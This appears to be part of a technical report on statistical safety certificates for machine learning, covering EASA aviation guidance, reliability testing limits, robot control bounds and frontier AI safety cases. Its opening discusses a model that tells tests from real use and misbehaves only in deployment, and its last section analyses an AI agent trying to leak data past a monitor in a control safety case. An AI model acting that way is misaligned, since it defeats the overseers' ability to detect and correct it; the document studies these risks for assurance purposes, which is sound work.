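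A tight certificate would also not rule out a model that can distinguish test inputs from real ones, behaving well on every test and badly in deployment. The two sets of inputs then come from distributions that do not overlap, so their total variation distance is 1 and the shift bound allows any error rate. A tighter posterior would not help, and a held-out test has the same weakness.

A better design is to score the model's responses to ordinary users. The auditor draws a random sample for review only after the model has responded, so the responses cannot depend on which ones are chosen, and the sample has the same distribution as the rest of the traffic in that period. If reviewers find no failures in 3,000 sampled responses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%.

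This method detects failures only after they have reached users, and it requires reviewers who can recognise them. It also covers only the period the auditor sampled. A model that starts misbehaving on a particular date, or when a particular opportunity arises, would pass every audit until then.

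## What do safety standards and safety cases ask for?

Europe's aviation regulator asks developers for a generalisation bound, an upper limit on how much worse a model does on new data than on its development data. But the regulator considers theoretical bounds for large neural networks too loose, and offers a held-out test as an alternative. The highest safety targets for whole aircraft systems are so strict that neither method can show a system meets them from a realistic number of examples.

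### European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began studying neural networks in 2019 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. When their first report came out in 2020, EASA called it a major step towards defining "learning assurance", its term for development standards adapted to models that learn from data. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up project on a network that detects other aircraft.

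In the process they recommend, developers evaluate a trained network on separate test data to find out what performance they can guarantee and how the network fails. The safety assessment uses both findings. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the same test data can invalidate the guarantee unless developers carefully control this reuse. Developers also have to check that the guarantee still holds when the network moves from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware.

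EASA's *Concept Paper* (second issue, March 2024) is guidance that anticipates formal rules. It sets out numbered objectives for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Objective LM-04 reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Under LM-14, the applicant should verify those bounds on the test data.

The bound that EASA has in mind has the same form as a PAC-Bayes certificate. The applicant states a tolerance for the gap between development and operational error, and a small probability that the gap exceeds it. EASA's worked example uses the VC dimension d and the number of training examples n:

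gap < √( [ d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ) ] / n )

EASA finds that these bounds are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data" for large models such as neural networks. It does not rule out that applicants could rely on sharper bounds in the foreseeable future.

A rough calculation supports this judgement. If the VC dimension of the MNIST network in the worked certificate equals its number of weights, 118,282, which is probably an underestimate, EASA's formula requires about 15 billion training images to keep the gap below one percentage point. For a network fixed in advance, about 15,000 held-out images are enough to limit the gap to one point at 95% confidence.

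EASA's printed formula can also make a vacuous bound look informative. It has d ln(2n/d) where the standard version has d(ln(2n/d) + 1), and the missing term matters when d is close to 2n. With 60,000 images, the printed formula limits the gap for the MNIST network to 17 points, while the standard formula gives a limit of 141 points.

Until sharper bounds are available, EASA suggests using bounds from the testing phase, which do not depend on the model's complexity. It notes the drawback that the applicant needs a large test set in addition to the training set. A developer could therefore address LM-04 with a binomial limit from a held-out test, without using PAC-Bayes or any other theory of how networks generalise.

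EASA wants safety-related applications to have a test set that shares no examples with the training data, whichever bound the applicant uses. This removes much of the practical appeal of a PAC-Bayes certificate, which is that it needs no test set. For the MNIST network with the 20.7% Gaussian certificate, the test that LM-14 calls for would give an error limit of about 12.5%, which supports the certificate but is also tighter. A PAC-Bayes bound could still help developers choose between models before the test, since EASA warns that changing a model after testing may mean collecting a new test set.

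The objectives on bounds already affect which systems can use the guidance. EASA expects applicants to find LM-04 and LM-14 harder to meet in unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels. Partly for that reason, it initially limits models trained this way to components with low assurance levels, whose failure would have less serious effects.

EASA also wants evidence that the data represent the system's operating conditions, and that the model stays stable under sensor noise and robust in snow or fog. It does not accept models that keep learning in service. Developers who compress a network to fit the aircraft's hardware must assess how compression affects its behaviour, so a bound for the original network is not enough.

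Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are still preparing an industry standard for developing and certifying machine learning in aviation. Their joint committee has worked on it since 2019 under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when the two bodies aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In early December 2026, EUROCAE still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

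### Testing the bounds on aviation tasks

EASA also oversaw MLEAP, a two-year research project on ways to meet EASA's objectives. EASA lists "generalisation guarantee" as one of the project's three technical themes. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024) reports the results. The consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE, and the software company Numalis.

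The MLEAP Consortium reviewed several families of bounds, including PAC-Bayes, and computed a selection of them for real networks. It began with FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, then turned to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. It found that bounds for relatively small networks could be tight enough to increase confidence that test performance would persist. The bounds for deep networks were vacuous, so it could draw no conclusion about them.

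In the collision-avoidance task, even a tight bound of a few per cent on the average cost error does not ensure correct commands. The network approximates a table that gives the cost of each possible command, and the drone follows the command with the lowest cost. If the two best commands differ in cost by 1%, errors of slightly more than 0.5% in opposite directions can make the drone choose the wrong one. The MLEAP Consortium gives a stricter threshold of 0.2%. One could instead certify the rate of wrong commands directly, or compare the network with every entry in the table, since the table is finite. The second method leaves no sampling error for the listed inputs, but inputs between them would still need checking.

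The MLEAP Consortium also connects generalisation to CS-25.1309, the European certification rule for systems on large aeroplanes. Safety assessments under this rule must allow for uncertainty by making conservative assumptions. For machine learning, the consortium suggests accurate or conservative measurements of generalisation. A loose bound can therefore be acceptable if the system is safe even at the certified error rate.

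However, the consortium does not think a bound alone is enough, because it depends on strong assumptions about how representative the data are. It recommends adding simulations, statistical tests, an analysis of the remaining errors, and conformal prediction, which gives a range of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. These are the consortium's views and do not commit EASA.

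### How many examples a required failure rate needs

For large aeroplanes, the guidance on CS-25.1309 sets stricter limits for more serious failures. Catastrophic failure conditions should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, hazardous ones once in ten million, and major ones once in 100,000.

The test-set formula requires about 3 million trials without a failure to certify a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. If a reviewer needs ten seconds to check each trial, 3 million checks take about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

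The table shows how many failure-free trials each target requires. For the test set, a trial can be one independent example or one hour of operation, but for the kl bound it must be an example. As in the earlier comparison, the last column uses the KL divergence from the worked MNIST certificate and assumes that it would not grow with more data.

| Target failure rate | Test set | kl bound, no KL divergence | kl bound, 1,176 nats |
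|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.1 million | 119 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 11.8 million | 1.2 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 130 million | 11.9 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 15.4 billion | 1.2 trillion |

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, so a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years to complete the test. Any change to the software would restart it.

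If the only evidence is n independent trials without a failure, no inequality can certify a failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Suppose a method did certify a lower rate. A system whose true rate lay between that rate and 3/n would pass all n trials more than 5% of the time. Each pass would produce a false certificate, so the method could not claim 95% confidence.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued against testing for such low rates in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected a common way of avoiding the long test, which is to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently.

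Suppose two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of one program's failures also affect the other, both fail together once in a million hours, which is 100 times as often. Showing that shared failures are rare enough requires a test about as long as the one the developers wanted to avoid. The same problem arises with neural networks, since two networks trained on the same images may well make the same mistakes.

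Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and that before testing every rate seems equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s)

A system that has run through a test without failing has only a one-half chance of surviving another period as long as the test. To be 99% sure that it will last 1,000 hours, we need 99,000 hours of testing without a failure.

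A much stronger claim needs strong evidence beyond testing. In a Bayesian analysis, that evidence can enter through the prior, as a belief that high failure rates are unlikely. A PAC-Bayes prior cannot use the evidence this way. A good one can bring the KL divergence close to zero, but the certificate must still hold for every possible data distribution, so the certificate can be no better than the third column of the table.

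### Giving the network a smaller share of the task

Aircraft designers do not usually rely on a single component to meet the whole safety target. The MLEAP Consortium cites railway and automotive examples in which machine learning performance fell far short of safety objectives. It lists techniques for reducing errors, including monitoring, using several different models, allowing a model to give no answer, and combining predictions over time.

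Suppose that another aircraft comes dangerously close once in 10,000 flight hours, that a network misses 20% of these aircraft, and that the pilots also miss one in 1,000 of those. The rate of undetected encounters is then

1/10,000 × 0.2 × 1/1,000 = 2 in 100 million per flight hour

This failure rate is 20 times the limit for catastrophic failures. If the network missed only 1% of encounters, the system would meet the limit. Developers could certify that miss rate from about 300 representative encounters without a miss, instead of 3 billion flight hours.

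The pilots' figure is now the harder one to support, because it covers only aircraft that the network has already missed. Haze that hides an aircraft from the camera probably hides it from the pilots too. Certifying that the pilots miss no more than one in 1,000 of these aircraft would take about 3,000 cases, with the pilots seeing the aircraft every time. If the network misses only 1% of aircraft, collecting those cases would take about 300,000 encounters.

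A certificate for this system should treat each encounter, rather than each picture, as one example. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, but successive pictures are nearly identical, so they do not count as 36,000 independent examples. The error rate per picture also does not give the rate of missed aircraft.

### Certificates for robots

*PAC-Bayes Control* (2021), by Anirudha Majumdar, Alec Farid and Anoopkumar Sonar, takes this approach to robot control. It treats a whole environment, such as a room with obstacles, as one example. A policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into actions, runs in each training environment and receives a loss between 0 and 1. The PAC-Bayes bound then limits the average loss in new environments from the same distribution. The paper applies the method to simulated obstacle avoidance and grasping, and to a small drone flying between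 real obstacles.

For neural network policies, the posterior is a factorised Gaussian fitted by stochastic gradient descent. For a finite list of policies, the posterior is a probability for each policy, so no Gaussian restriction is needed, and convex optimisation finds the best posterior. The KL divergence is also small in the finite case, because with 50 policies and a uniform prior it cannot exceed ln 50, or about 3.9 nats.

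Suppose a developer chooses a mix of 50 policies that crashes in 5% of 1,000 training environments. At 95% confidence, the kl bound gives an upper limit of about 8.9% on the crash rate in new environments. If the same mix crashed in 5% of 1,000 environments not used for training, the upper limit from that test would be about 6.3%. The difference is modest, and a developer with few environments might prefer to use them all for training.

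If the training environments come from a simulator, tests on a real robot are needed to check that the simulator is realistic, and a few tests can detect only large discrepancies. Even after 20 flights without a crash, the crash rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

*Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020), by Allen Ren, Sushant Veer and Majumdar, extends the method to a robot arm that grasps mugs and pushes objects. The robot first learns a range of behaviours from human demonstrations. A short list of numbers selects among these behaviours, and the PAC-Bayes posterior is a distribution over only those numbers, so the KL divergence does not include a term for every weight in the network.

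### Safety cases for frontier AI models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and rail have long used them, and researchers have begun to adapt them to the most capable AI models. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

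In 2024, Arthur Goemans, Marie Buhl and colleagues published a template for an argument of the first kind, about hacking. The developer describes how an attacker could use the model, designs tasks that represent the steps of such an attack, and measures how well the model does on them. If the model fails all 100 tasks in a test, the binomial upper limit on its success rate is 3% at 95% confidence.

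That limit applies to tasks chosen in the same way as the 100. It does not account for the tasks being materially easier or harder than real attacks, or for testers failing to bring out the model's full ability. A PAC-Bayes bound would not help with either problem, and the binomial limit already covers sampling error if the model never trained on the tasks.

In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues consider an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to leak sensitive data. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, builds versions of the agent that try to leak data in a test environment. The developer uses the results to estimate the probability of a leak in deployment. The argument depends on the red team making full use of the model's abilities, and on the controls working at least as well in deployment as in the test.

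Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of missing each attempted leak, independently of the others. If the agent can keep trying after being caught, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. If the company shuts the agent down as soon as the monitor catches it, the chance of a leak stays at 1%, because the first attempt either succeeds or ends the agent's access. The shutdown rule therefore reduces the risk far more than a slightly tighter limit on the monitor's error rate would.

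A PAC-Bayes certificate could supply the error rate of such a monitor, especially when developers adapt an existing model with few labelled examples, as Lamb and colleagues did for their safety judges. The examples must be a random sample of the attempts that the monitor will face. A red team's attacks are not such a sample, because the team searches for the attacks most likely to succeed and changes its approach when one fails. The team's success rate may be a good warning of what a determined attacker could do, but a bound that assumes independent examples does not apply to it.
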